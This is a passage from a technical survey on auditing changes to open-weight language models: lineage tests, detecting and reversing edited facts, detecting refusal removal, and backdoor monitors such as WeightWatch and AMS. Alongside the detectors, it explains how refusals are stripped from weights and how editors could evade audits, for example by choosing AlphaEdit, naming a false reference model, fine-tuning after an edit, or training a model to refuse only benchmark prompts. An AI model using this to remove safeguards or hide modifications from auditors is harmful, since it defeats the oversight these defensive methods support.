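Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine the weights with the model's behaviour. They reason that whatever the parent knew should be either still present in the child or accounted for by the weight difference. To test a claimed parent and child, they take the parent as the reference model and build a third model:

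evolution model = parent's initial weights − ΔW

For language models, the test puts 300 questions to the parent, the child and the evolution model, collects five answers to each, and turns the answers into lists of numbers. A small trained network combines the lists for the child and the evolution model, and the test score is the similarity between the result and the parent's list.

Parents and children usually scored above 0.7 and unrelated models below 0.2. In one family of image classifiers, grandparents scored around 0.55 and great-grandparents around 0.42. This gives the method an advantage over centred signatures, which can't distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. By setting a high threshold, an auditor can reject a false claim that a more distant relative is the parent. For the Llama 3 family, a true parent outscored a false one about 98% of the time, although that test used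 siblings in place of grandparents.

For ordinary detection, the method found 97% of true relationships among Llama 3.1 8B models and 99% among Qwen2.5 1.5B models, with false positive rates of 2% and 1%. Results were similar for twenty more models from four other families, but that sample is too small to estimate a 1% error rate with much precision.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Shang and colleagues present the match in knowledge as necessary for descent, so passing the test doesn't prove descent. Their argument that unrelated models can't pass relies on assumptions about how fine-tuning changes weights. In one family of image classifiers, the detection rate fell from 99% to 43% when they replaced the trained network with simple addition. So the method depends heavily on what the trained network learned from known families, and may work less well on edits unlike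 those in its training set.

The method also needs a model's initial weights, which an outside auditor may not have because developers seldom publish them. For the Llama tests, the researchers used Meta's base model in place of the initial weights and fine-tuned versions of it as the parents. An auditor testing descent from the base model itself would need a different substitute.

| Change | Centred residual signatures | Knowledge-evolution test |
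|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Score of 0.98 after brief further training; 0.336 for CodeLlama | 97–99% detected in the two main language-model families |
| Pruning | At least 0.855 with up to 70% of weights removed | 98–99% detected in image classifiers with 10% removed; much weaker in language models after heavy pruning |
| Quantisation | 0.999 at 8 and 6 bits | Not among the reported attacks; small random changes to the weights had little effect |
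| Merging | In tiny networks, the score rose with the reference model's share | Some merged models among those tested, but no separate rate |
| Distillation | Near 0, as intended | 36–76% detected in image classifiers, after distilling the copy back into the parent's architecture |

Thakur and Khoury count a model as a descendant only if it inherited weights, which excludes distilled models. Shang and colleagues also try to identify models that a thief has distilled from a stolen one to hide its origin. The narrower definition is better for auditing weight edits, since a distilled model has no meaningful weight difference (ΔW) from its teacher.

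Neither set of experiments includes calculated fact edits or refusal removal. These usually change the weights much less than continued training does, so the modified models' centred scores should stay close to 1.

### Reconstructing a family tree

These tests compare two models at a time, but an auditor may not know which parent to suspect. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct the family tree of a collection of checkpoints from their weights alone. They estimate that doing this for a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models a day.

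False positives may be a harder problem than speed. An auditor can save time by computing each model's centred signature once and reusing it, and by comparing new uploads only with a short list of popular base models. But at a false positive rate of 2%, testing a thousand unrelated uploads against one parent would flag about 20 of them, and testing them against a hundred parents would produce about 2,000 false matches. A platform could use such results to decide which uploads to investigate, but they would not be enough evidence to accuse anyone.

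A merged model has several parents, so it doesn't fit in a simple tree. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods mostly assume a single parent and can't accurately estimate how much each one contributed. Thakur and Khoury's score does rise with a parent's share, but they tested this only on 40 pairs of very small networks. For now, an auditor could use the score to check the parents that a provider names in its public training summary, but would have trouble discovering a parent that the provider left out.

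### Choosing a reference model

Once the auditor knows the family, they need to find the exact version to use as the reference model. Suppose someone removes the refusals from Llama 2 Chat. The edited copy would probably score about 0.995 against the Llama 2 base model and even closer to 1 against the chat version. If the auditor chose the base model, ΔW would include all the changes from Meta's chat training, and the much smaller refusal edit would be easy to miss.

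The model with the highest score is a good first candidate for the parent, but it could be a sibling or even a descendant, and the true parent may never have been released. Release dates, signatures and public logs can help establish which model came first. If the editor reordered the hidden units, the auditor has to restore their original order before subtracting, or nearly every entry of ΔW in those blocks will be meaningless. Alignment methods can usually do this, though they take longer than the lineage test.

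Auditors also need a reliable source for the reference checkpoint. A publisher's signature shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but the publisher could have made undisclosed edits before signing it. An auditor who kept only the hash can verify a copy of the checkpoint but has to get that copy from someone else, because the weights can't be recovered from the hash. The rules in Europe and the American states don't clearly require developers to keep old checkpoints, so auditors who expect to need a reference should save the signed files at release.

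Even when measured against the right parent, a lineage score gives very little information about the edit. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna differ by only 0.001 in their scores against the base model, although different teams trained them on different data. CodeLlama's lower score suggests a larger change, but not that the change concerned programming. A copy edited to correct one fact and a copy edited to remove refusals could both score above 0.99.

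## Finding and reversing edited facts

An auditor who knows which model a checkpoint came from still has to find the edit. Changing one stored fact is a useful test case because the editor needs no training run and may not have to document the change. But the edit leaves a pattern in the weights, which researchers have used to work out the new answer and restore the old one. Their success depends heavily on how the editor made the change.

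### How a rank-one edit stores a new fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) is a well-known way to change a single fact. As Youssef and colleagues describe it, the editor first locates the part of the model that retrieves facts, usually a block in one of the middle layers. ROME changes only one of the block's two main matrices, the one that takes the hidden units as input.

Suppose an editor wants the model to complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, summarise the calculation. When the model reads the last token of "Malaysia", the matrix receives a list of numbers, k, that represents the subject. The editor runs a short optimisation to find a list, t, that would lead the model to answer "Singapore" if the matrix produced it. The edit makes the matrix turn k into t:

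W′ = W + u vᵀ, with u = (t − Wk) / (vᵀk)

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. Their difference, ΔW, is a rank-one matrix, the product of the column u and the row vᵀ. vᵀk is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of v and k and adding the results. For the input k, the edited matrix produces Wk + u(vᵀk), which equals t. A suitable u exists for any v as long as vᵀk is not zero. ROME uses statistics on the layer's usual inputs to choose a v whose product with k is large and whose product with most other inputs is small, so other facts change little.

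For example, take k = (1, 0, 0), t = (1, 4, 8) and v = (1, 0, 0), with a W that leaves every input unchanged. Then Wk is (1, 0, 0), vᵀk is 1, and u is (0, 4, 8):

```
original W        edited W'         difference ΔW
1   0   0         1   0   0         0   0   0
0   1   0         4   1   0         4   0   0
0   0   1         8   0   1         8   0   0
```

The edited matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 4, 8) but still leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) unchanged.

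An auditor with the right reference model can detect such an edit by subtracting the weights, because ΔW is zero in every matrix but one, where it has rank one. In principle, the auditor could then look for the subject of the edited fact by running a list of names through the model and seeing which gives the largest vᵀk.

The edit also leaves a trace that is visible from W′ alone. The rows of W are at right angles, so the cosine similarity between any two is 0. The rows of W′ all point roughly towards (1, 0, 0), so their average similarity is about 0.98. This edit is unrealistically large for its matrix, but the same effect appears in some real models.

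### Editing many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeated edits eventually interfere with each other. Jiang and colleagues left ROME out of their tests with 1,000 edits because it performed so poorly at that scale. They did include SimIE, which corrects each new ROME edit to account for earlier ones.

MEMIT calculates a batch of edits together and, in tests by Youssef and colleagues, spread them over five matrices. Editing a thousand facts can give each matrix a ΔW of rank up to 1,000, which is much harder to recognise than a single direction. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but restricts the change to directions that barely affect the knowledge the editor wants to preserve. As a side effect, this makes the edit less prominent in the weights.

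MEND uses a second network, trained to turn a new fact into changes to the model's weights. MALMEN extends this approach to large batches of facts.

### Inferring the new answer from the weights

Youssef and colleagues developed a method called EditScope to recover the new answer ("Singapore" in the example) without the editing prompt or any list of suspected facts. The auditor first makes several hundred known edits, each in a fresh copy of the base model, and keeps the edited matrices. The auditor then:

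1. Adds five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary, to serve as a fixed input.
2. Puts one of the edited matrices into the model.
3. Trains the other weights in a single layer so that the model responds to the fixed input with that edit's new answer.
4. Repeats this for all the known edits, then puts in the suspect matrix and reads the output.

The input is fixed, so the model can get the answer only from the matrix. The researchers trained on 600 edits covering 20 kinds of fact, such as a person's employer or native language, and tested on new edits. For ROME, EditScope identified the right answer for 99% of edits in GPT2-XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. On 11 kinds of fact outside the training set, accuracy ranged from 87% for Qwen to nearly 100% for GPT2-XL.

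Results for other editing methods varied much more. Accuracy was above 99% for MEND on the two GPT models. For MEMIT it was 91% on Qwen but only 66% on Mistral 7B, and for AlphaEdit it was below 3% on both models tested. This is probably because ROME makes the new answer unnaturally strong and AlphaEdit does not. Someone who wants to hide an edit could therefore defeat EditScope by using AlphaEdit. All these tests used models with a single edited fact, so they don't show whether EditScope could list the answers in a model with hundreds of edited facts.

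The researchers describe the auditor as having no access to the original weights, which is true when the suspect matrix is tested. But the training edits all start from an unedited copy of the model, so whoever prepares EditScope needs that copy and could subtract it from the suspect checkpoint to find ΔW exactly. EditScope would still be useful, because someone looking at the numbers in ΔW couldn't tell that they encode "Singapore".

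The answer is only part of an edited fact. In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted the kind of fact from the edited matrix. It picked the correct kind out of 30 in 65% of cases on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. From the answer and the kind of fact, an auditor might learn that someone had changed a capital city to Singapore, but would still have to find out which country the edit concerned.

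### Telling edited weights from unedited ones

An auditor can first test whether a matrix has been edited by measuring the similarity between its rows, as in the example above. In GPT2-XL, the average similarity was about 0.0001 in the unedited matrix, and ROME edits raised it to between 0.006 and 0.018. These values stood out clearly from those of every other layer, so the auditor can find the edited layer without a reference model.

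The test fails on Llama 3. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in a ROME edit move in the same direction, but in Llama 3 about half move one way and half the other, so their effects on the average cancel out.

Youssef and colleagues also tried a behavioural test. They removed the strongest directions from a matrix one at a time, up to 15, and had the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages after each removal. Edited matrices gave more varied continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original, while Llama 3 produced 1.84 and 1.36. The researchers give no false positive rate for judging a single matrix, and the gap for Llama 3 is small enough that some unedited matrices could look edited.

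### Reversing an edit without the original weights

If an edit is stronger than anything else in its matrix, removing the matrix's strongest directions should remove the edit. Singular value decomposition splits the edited matrix from the example into three directions with strengths of about 9.05, 1 and 0.11. The first is almost the same as the edit. Without that direction, the matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into roughly (0.01, 0, 0), so the new answer is gone but the old one, (1, 0, 0), is not restored. The removal also damages the other outputs, because this matrix has only three directions. A matrix in a real model has thousands, so removing a few does much less damage.

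Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model:

| Model | Original output restored, one direction removed | Best result | New answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94% (11 removed) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (14 removed) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (15 removed) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% (12 removed) | 26% |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest direction is nearly identical to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several strong directions, so removing one does little to reverse it. Removing 15 directions did not visibly harm Llama 3's general abilities, since it did about as well as the edited model on six standard language tests.

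These percentages overstate how often the original fact returned, because the researchers compared only the next token. The method is better at removing a false answer than at recovering the true one. Before one AlphaEdit edit, Llama 3 continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70". After the edit and its reversal, it continued with "the age of 88", which counted as a success because the first token matched.

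Choosing how many directions to remove is also hard. For ROME, removing anywhere from about 10 to 15 works nearly as well as removing the best number. But the best results for AlphaEdit required removing 475 directions from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL, which restored 81% of outputs, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 64%. The Llama 3 figure is more than half the directions in each matrix, and the tests of general ability did not cover removals on this scale. An auditor who doesn't know the editing method could remove far too few directions or far too many, and would have trouble telling which without the original model's outputs.

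### Checking a suspected fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, covers a narrower case. The auditor already has a particular fact to check, such as the capital of Malaysia, and wants to know whether the model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit.

The detector relies on the model's unusual confidence in edited facts. The auditor asks about a fact in new words, then records the model's internal activations at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. A simple classifier, trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, uses these numbers to predict whether the fact was edited.

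The researchers measured the detector's performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the detector flagged. On GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the detector scored 91 to 98% for ROME and 74 to 89% for MEMIT. It did worse on MEND and MALMEN, where the lowest score was 54%. Using the probabilities alone often worked about as well as using both kinds of evidence. An auditor could therefore sometimes detect edits without white-box access, but few hosted services are likely to reveal 1,000 probabilities per token.

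False alarms would be a problem for anyone checking a long list of facts, as with lineage tests. The test sets appear to contain equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. If so, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts in its best case for ROME and about 20% in one of the MEMIT tests.

An auditor can train a detector without examples of edits to the suspect model. A detector trained on edits to GPT2-XL scored 95% on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version of that model, compared with 97% on the original. The training examples should still come from the editing method used on the suspect model, because the researchers did not test whether a detector trained on one method could recognise another.

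### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Removing a matrix's strongest directions removes all its edits, including any the owner made to bring the model up to date. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a way to reverse only selected edits. For each edit to reverse, the auditor supplies the subject and the kind of fact, but doesn't need the original model or a list of the other edits.

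The method takes the strongest 256 or 512 directions in the edited matrix and attaches a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each number in them. It trains only the multipliers, so that the model's outputs for the selected facts match those of the same model with all of these directions removed, which roughly approximates the original model. A penalty discourages changes to how the model processes words other than the subject.

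The table shows the results when the researchers reversed 50 edits made with false facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset. "Reversed" is the share of selected facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and "kept" is the share of other edits for which the next token still matched the edited model's.

| Model and editing method | 100 edits in the model | 1,000 edits in the model |
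|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SimIE | 98% reversed, 73% kept | 92% reversed, 36% kept |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 84% reversed, 84% kept | 80% reversed, 76% kept |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 59% reversed, 55% kept | 30% reversed, 28% kept |

The results get worse as edits accumulate, probably because the edits' directions start to overlap. The decline is small for AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL and severe for MEMIT on Llama 3. Even the figures for 100 edits are somewhat inflated, because 18 to 33% of the selected facts already matched the original before any reversal.

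Reversal also depends on wording. The researchers trained the multipliers on paraphrases of the editing prompts, then tested them on the exact prompts. For 100 ROME edits to Llama 3, the match with the original model fell from 76% on the paraphrases to 46% on the exact prompts. An auditor who checked only paraphrases could think an edit was gone when the original wording still triggered it.

A simpler approach is to edit the facts back. Jiang and colleagues did this with AlphaEdit, using the outputs of the same rough stand-in as the target. When they reversed a single fact, this usually preserved nearly all the other edits and often worked as well as their own method. Their method did better mainly when they reversed 50 facts at once from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. For one known false fact, editing it back is probably the better choice.

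### What the auditor has to know

| Method | Editing method | Edited layer | Suspected fact | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | No | No | No | Yes |
| EditScope | Yes, to make training edits | Yes | No | Yes, to make training edits |
| Row similarity | Tested on ROME only | No | No | No |
| Variety of continuations | Tested on ROME only | Yes | No | Useful for setting a threshold |
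| Removing the strongest directions | Needed to choose how many | Yes | No | Only to check the result |
| The 2024 detector | Yes | No | Yes | The same or a related model, to make training edits |
| Selective reversal | Not directly | Yes | Yes | No |

If an auditor does not know which layer was edited, they could try each one, but this would take more work and produce more false positives. Combining the methods also combines their errors. Jiang and colleagues assume a detector has already found the facts to reverse, and did not test what happens when it flags the wrong ones.

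### Fine-tuning or quantisation after the edit

None of the three papers tests whether these methods still work if someone fine-tunes or quantises the model after editing it. The researchers tested the 2024 detector on instruction-tuned models, but they apparently made the edits after the instruction tuning.

Quantisation is probably the smaller problem for ROME edits. Rounding errors are small and should barely affect a matrix's strongest directions, where Youssef and colleagues found most of each ROME edit. Very coarse rounding could still obscure the edit. EditScope might work poorly on rounded matrices at first, but the auditor could round the training edits in the same way. The effect on AlphaEdit edits, which are spread across many weaker directions, is harder to predict.

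Fine-tuning could hide an edit better, even from an auditor with the reference model, because ΔW would then contain both changes. If the two were equally large in the edited matrix and did not overlap, the edit would be obvious, with about half the energy of ΔW in a single direction. If the edit were a tenth as large as the fine-tuning update, it would account for only about 1% of the energy. The strongest direction in Altaf's ordinary fine-tune accounted for 4.2%, so the edit would no longer stand out. Fine-tuning might also reduce the model's unusual confidence in the edited fact, which would weaken the 2024 detector, or it might erase the fact.

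To measure whether the tests still detect edits after fine-tuning or quantisation, an auditor could make known edits to an open model, fine-tune or quantise copies of it, and repeat the tests. Until someone does this, a negative result on a fine-tuned checkpoint is weak evidence that nobody edited its facts.

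## Detecting whether refusals have been removed

Removing refusals changes how a model handles a whole class of requests, whereas a fact edit may change only a single answer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models that people uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 after deliberately weakening or removing refusals. Other users compressed and reposted these models 8,164 times. Excluding these reposts, uploads rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals with one command.

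10a Labs found these models largely by searching for telltale keywords, so its count mostly covers models whose makers advertised the edit. An auditor also needs a test that works when a model's label doesn't mention the edit. In July 2026, Hurtado proposed one and tried it on public checkpoints.

### How the edit changes the weights

*INSEP*, a paper on defending models against refusal removal, describes the basic method. The editor runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records the activations. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones gives the refusal direction, r, which the editor scales to length one. The editor then removes this direction from the output of many of the model's matrices:

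W′ = W − r rᵀW

rᵀW is a single row of numbers, so ΔW has rank one. If r is (1, 0, 0), for example, the edit sets the first row of W to zero and leaves the other rows unchanged. The edited matrix cannot produce output along r for any input.

### The two measures

Hurtado's audit requires the weights of both the candidate and a trusted reference model. The first measure, the activation gap, shows how far the candidate still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones along the reference model's refusal direction. Hurtado used 500 pairs of prompts, matching each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic that starts with the same verb. In each layer of the middle third of the model, the auditor averages the activations at the last token of the prompt, then calculates:

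gap = average over these layers of rᵀ(harmful mean − harmless mean)

ρ = gap of the candidate / gap of the reference model

If the gap is 8 in the reference model and 2 in the candidate, ρ is 0.25. An intact model scores near 1, and removing refusals pushes the score towards 0. Dividing by the reference model's gap makes scores comparable across model families whose activations differ in scale.

The second measure is the share of the weight difference's energy in its strongest direction:

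E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The σs are the singular values of ΔW, from largest to smallest. If they are 3, 1 and 1, E₁ is 9/11, or about 0.82. The auditor averages E₁ over two matrices in each of the middle layers. Cleanly removing one direction gives an average of 1, far higher than an ordinary fine-tune gives.

### Where each measure fails

The activation gap covers only one direction, so it can miss an edit that removes refusals along several, as Hurtado found with models made using Heretic. The gap also works poorly on reasoning models, because the auditor measures activations at the end of the prompt and these models may decide whether to refuse later, while writing out their reasoning.

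Hurtado argues that E₁ catches both cases because the edits remain low-rank, but this depends on how the editor combines the directions. If an edit uses a different direction in each layer, ΔW still has rank one in every matrix. If it removes three equally strong directions from the same matrix, E₁ is only 1/3.

E₁ has the opposite weakness, because it also flags other low-rank edits. After Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, the model refused every test prompt, but E₁ was still 1. In another experiment, Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to r. E₁ was again 1, but the model gave no unsafe answers and ρ stayed at 0.99. Removing r itself brought ρ close to 0 and produced unsafe answers to 75% of the prompts. The gap can therefore distinguish edits that have the same E₁.

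Used alone with a cut-off of 0.5, the gap caught 63% of the altered checkpoints in Hurtado's main test and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. E₁ caught 90% and wrongly flagged 22%. To combine them, Hurtado converts each measure into a number of standard deviations above or below the average for a comparison set, written z, and adds the two:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

Because of the minus sign, a smaller gap gives a higher score. A checkpoint whose gap is one standard deviation below average and whose E₁ is two above would score 3.

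### Results on public checkpoints

Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 checkpoints based on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and fully processed 71 of them on a single computer. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies other models' replies, classified 57 of the 71 as giving unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Hurtado excluded the other 14 because they still refused. The comparison group was 37 separate checkpoints with harmless edits: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models.

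The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Measure | AUROC | Detection rate, unseen families | False positive rate, unseen families | Balanced accuracy, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Activation gap (ρ) | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
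| Weight energy (E₁) | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |

With the best cut-off for these 94 checkpoints, the combined score missed four of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless ones. These figures are somewhat too favourable because Hurtado chose the cut-off using the same checkpoints. The last three columns come from a fairer test. Hurtado left out one model family at a time, set the cut-off using the others and applied it to that family. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models not flagged.

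The four missed models were ordinary abliterations, so the problems with multiple directions and reasoning models don't explain the misses. Two of the five false alarms were merges, though merges made up only about a quarter of the harmless group.

It is also unclear whether the audit works better than asking a model harmful questions and reading the answers, since that is essentially how Hurtado decided which checkpoints were altered. The main reason to look inside the model is that an editor could train it to refuse the prompts in well-known tests and comply with others (Messenger, 2026, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*). If such a model had been in the registry, Hurtado would probably have excluded it for still refusing, so the results don't show whether the audit would catch one.

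### When few uploads are altered

Suppose a platform audits 10,000 uploads, and 1% of them are models with their refusals removed. At the rates for unseen families, the audit flags about 90 of those 100 models and 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 13 is correct.

A rate of 1% is plausible for a site like Hugging Face. 10a Labs counted roughly 900 to 1,100 uncensored uploads a month in early 2026, and Casper and colleagues estimated that the total number of new uploads is possibly thousands a day. But many uncensored models have names that reveal the edit, so they can be found without an audit. If only 0.1% of uploads hide such an edit, the audit would flag nine edited models along with about 1,100 harmless files.

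The false positive rate is uncertain because Hurtado had only 37 harmless checkpoints. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%, or about 300 to 2,200 false alarms in the original example. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.9%, which is too low to establish with 37 harmless checkpoints even if the detector flagged none of them. It would take about 300 harmless checkpoints without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

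Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged uploads manually rather than rejecting them. A platform could start by testing the flagged models' behaviour. Messenger's test with 20 harmful prompts took two to three minutes per model, so testing all 1,179 flagged files would take 40 to 60 hours on one graphics processor. The test would clear many of the false alarms, but it would also clear a model that someone had trained to refuse those 20 prompts.

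### Choosing the reference model

An uploader can defeat the audit by naming a false reference. If someone removes a model's refusals and names another copy without refusals as its parent, subtracting the two sets of weights cancels much of the edit. Neither model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, so their gaps are also similar. Hurtado tried this with two altered checkpoints, and both passed, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73. If the uploader names the candidate as its own reference, ΔW is zero and ρ is exactly 1.

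This trick requires no training, so the auditor should get the reference from a source the uploader doesn't control, such as a checkpoint signed by its publisher. Hurtado also suggests auditing the declared parent for missing refusals, but has not tested the idea. That audit would also need a trusted reference.

Accidentally comparing an edited model with the wrong reference model can affect the audit less if the two references are related. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the base model instead of the instruction-tuned version the editor had started from. E₁ fell from 1 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the edit.

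Using the base model by mistake may hide the edit more in other models. Removing one of 4,096 equally strong output directions changes a matrix by 1/64 of its size, or about 1.6%. Altaf found that instruction tuning changed weights by 1% to 13%. If the auditor made this mistake with a model at 1%, the refusal edit would still account for about 70% of the energy in ΔW. At 13%, it would account for only about 1%.

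Using the wrong base model could also distort the activation gap. By Messenger's measure, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B separates harmful prompts from harmless ones about eight times as strongly as the base model does. Dividing by the base model's smaller gap could make an altered model look intact. Hurtado reports only E₁ for the Qwen3 example, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

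ρ can be unreliable even with the right reference, if the reference's own gap is small. *INSEP* (2026) reduces the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, so that removing that direction no longer removes the refusals. If developers adopt this defence, auditors may need a different activation measure for those models.

Compressed copies make up about 70% of the original and reposted models in the 10a Labs count, and they create a similar problem for E₁. If rounding changes a matrix by 5% of its size, a 1.6% refusal edit would account for only about 9% of the energy in ΔW. Hurtado's harmless group included no quantised models. The activation gap may survive compression better, since Messenger found that rounding the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to as few as four bits changed its separation by at most 4.4%.

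Finally, someone who controls a model's weights can train it to evade both measures while it still answers harmful requests, even if the auditor has the right reference.

### Earlier monitors

Hurtado adapted both measures from tools with other purposes. E₁ comes from WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) designed in *Watch the Weights* to monitor a fine-tuned model while people use it. WeightWatch needs the base model but none of the training data. It takes the 20 strongest directions of ΔW in each of two matrices per layer and records how closely activations from normal traffic align with them. It then flags any prompt or reply whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

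Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, in which a secret trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered replies in eight of nine setups and 67% in the ninth, with false positive rates below 1%. These false positive rates are not directly comparable with Hurtado's, because they count flagged prompts and replies instead of flagged models. WeightWatch can detect when a prompt activates something the fine-tuning added, but it requires traffic to monitor, and a platform checking a new upload has none. Hurtado's E₁ can be computed from the two sets of weights alone.

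The activation gap is closer to AMS, Messenger's scanner, which has two tests. The first needs no reference model. It measures the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, and a model passes if the distance is more than 3.5. The second compares the direction between those averages with the same direction in a trusted reference model. A model passes if the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the distance has changed by less than 20%.

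Messenger tried AMS on 14 models and found four kinds of safety change:

| Change | Example | Separation | Similarity to the reference direction | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without refusals | Dolphin 2.9, based on Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Standard refusal removal | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 (5.7 before the edit) | 0.55 | 93% |
| A variant of refusal removal | Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 (4.7 before) | 0.83 | 100% |
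| Fine-tuning to comply | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 (5.7 before) | Largely unchanged | 97% |

When Google released the tool in April 2026, its *Introducing AMS* (2026) claimed that the separation "collapses" when someone removes a model's safety training. Messenger's later results show that the separation can remain almost intact in a model that complies with nearly every request. The first test misses both the Gemma model and DarkIdol. When each model was classified using cut-offs set on the other 13, the test classified 10 of the 14 correctly.

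Messenger credits the second test with catching the Gemma model, but the result depends on which layer the auditor checks. At the layer AMS selects, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 only at other layers. Neither test catches DarkIdol.

The first AMS test also flags Mistral's official 7B instruction model, which complied with 95% of the harmful prompts. This model refused little to begin with, and nobody had edited it to remove refusals. The flag is useful to a company choosing a safe model, but not to an auditor looking for an edit. Hurtado's ratio avoids this problem because it compares a model with its unedited version, so an unedited model scores exactly 1.

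On Hurtado's checkpoints from unseen families, the first AMS test detected 35% of the altered models, the second detected 42%, and the activation gap detected 83%. The gap's false alarm rate was also higher, at 27% compared with 6% and 20% for the AMS tests, so the difference in detection rates overstates its advantage.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had compared weight-based and activation-based methods for studying a fine-tuned model. Hurtado's results are a partial exception, though they cover only refusal removal, not changes of an unknown kind.

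### Lost refusals and actual harm

A small activation gap and a high E₁ suggest that a model has lost its refusal mechanism, but they don't measure how much it could help someone cause harm. A weak model may comply with every request and still give useless answers. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, distinguishes compliance from uplift, which is what the model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources.

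Hurtado had a second classifier judge 59 of the checkpoints by whether their replies were harmful rather than by whether the model refused. The two classifiers agreed on 55. In three of the four disagreements, the model had complied without writing anything the second classifier labeled harmful.

Models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Hurtado cites research in which training a model to comply barely changed its internal representation of harm. This might explain why DarkIdol still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones while answering nearly all of them.

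An auditor would also need to test a model's capabilities to decide whether removing its refusals significantly increased its systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Existing tests of the reference model could provide much of this evidence, since removing refusals leaves most abilities unchanged. But if the reference model refused some of the dangerous questions, its scores could understate its capabilities, and the auditor would learn more by testing the altered copy.

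## Looking for an undisclosed change of unknown kind

Tests for edited facts and missing refusals depend on the auditor knowing what to look for. But an auditor may know only that someone could have changed the model. For example, a contractor might have returned a fine-tuned model that behaves slightly oddly, or a publisher might have replaced a file without explaining why. The auditor has to determine whether the weights changed and, if they did, locate the change and explain what it does.

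Subtracting the right reference model's weights is enough to detect a change and locate it. But a contractor who fine-tuned the model exactly as agreed would also have changed nearly every weight, so the auditor has to explain the difference to notice a change the contractor didn't disclose. The table shows how far each method has got in published tests.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Detects a change | Locates it | Explains it |
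|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Both sets of weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditing agent | The training data, and answers from both models | Harmful changes only, about half the time | No | Often, if the data gives it away |
| Activation comparison | Both models' activations | Narrow fine-tunes | Not tested | The general subject, sometimes details |
| Decoding the weight difference | Both sets of weights | Not by itself | By layer | Sometimes a telling word |
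| Learned detector | One set of weights, and thousands of similar models for training | Usually, in tiny models | Yes, in tiny models | No |
| Language model reading the weights | The weights of two models to compare | Sometimes | No | Usually wrongly |

### Agents that audit fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models risk letting them train away the safeguards. Checking the uploaded examples one at a time may not help, since each can look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent to investigate a fine-tuned model before the company makes it available. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, with tools for:

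- reading individual training examples
- summarising the whole dataset
- sending the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- adapting that benchmark to a suspected attack
- writing and running Python code

The agent had no access to the weights. It could use its tools in any order and ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

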